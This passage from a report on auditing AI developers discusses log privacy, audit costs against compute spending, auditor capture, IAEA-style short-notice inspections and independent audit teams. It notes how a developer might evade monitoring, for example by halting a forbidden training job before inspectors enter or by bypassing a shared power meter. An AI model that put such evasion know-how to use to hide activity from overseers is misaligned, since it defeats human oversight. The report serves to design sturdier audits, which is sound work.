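Monitoring can also expose secrets. Logs may contain customers' medical records, and some AI companies let customers forbid any storage of their prompts. On-site work and random sampling reduce the risk, as they do for embedded evaluators. A company could also keep the data for only a few days, and both sides could agree on a secure computer that analyses the data and releases only the result.

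Nuclear inspections show that surprise visits can be compatible with protecting trade secrets. The design of the machines that enrich uranium is highly sensitive, partly because a state could copy it to make weapons. At some plants, the IAEA is still allowed to enter the halls that contain these machines at short notice, but its inspectors may only carry out agreed activities there, such as looking around, taking samples and checking seals.

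The direct cost of an audit would be small compared with what a large developer spends on computing. At $2 an hour, running 100,000 chips for a year costs about $1.75 billion, so an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit that cost $5 million a year would add about 0.3%. The indirect costs could be higher. If the monitoring slowed the chips by 1%, the lost work would be worth $17.5 million a year, and a company whose chips lacked suitable security features might have to replace them. A multimillion-dollar audit would be out of proportion for a developer with a few hundred chips, which could not train a very large model in secret anyway.

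### Auditors who stay too long

An auditor who works with the same people for years may come to like them and accept explanations that a stranger would question. The auditor may also have helped design the monitoring, and so be reluctant to conclude that it has failed. These risks are a disadvantage of continuous work compared with separate audits. Replacing the whole team every year would avoid them, but the auditors would then always be new to the company's systems.

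Short-notice inspections can combine the resident team's experience with a fresh view. The resident team keeps watching, while inspectors who have never worked at the company arrive on a random day. These inspectors are good at finding things that nobody can move in an hour, such as an undeclared row of servers or a second power cable. They are less good at catching software, since an engineer can stop a forbidden job before they get inside. To detect such a job, they need logs that the company could not change after it learned of the visit. If the company delays or refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

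AAL-4 also calls for several audit teams with no shared dependencies. If two teams read the same power meter and somebody has bypassed it, both will report that nothing is wrong. The second team would do better to ask the electricity company how much power it delivered.
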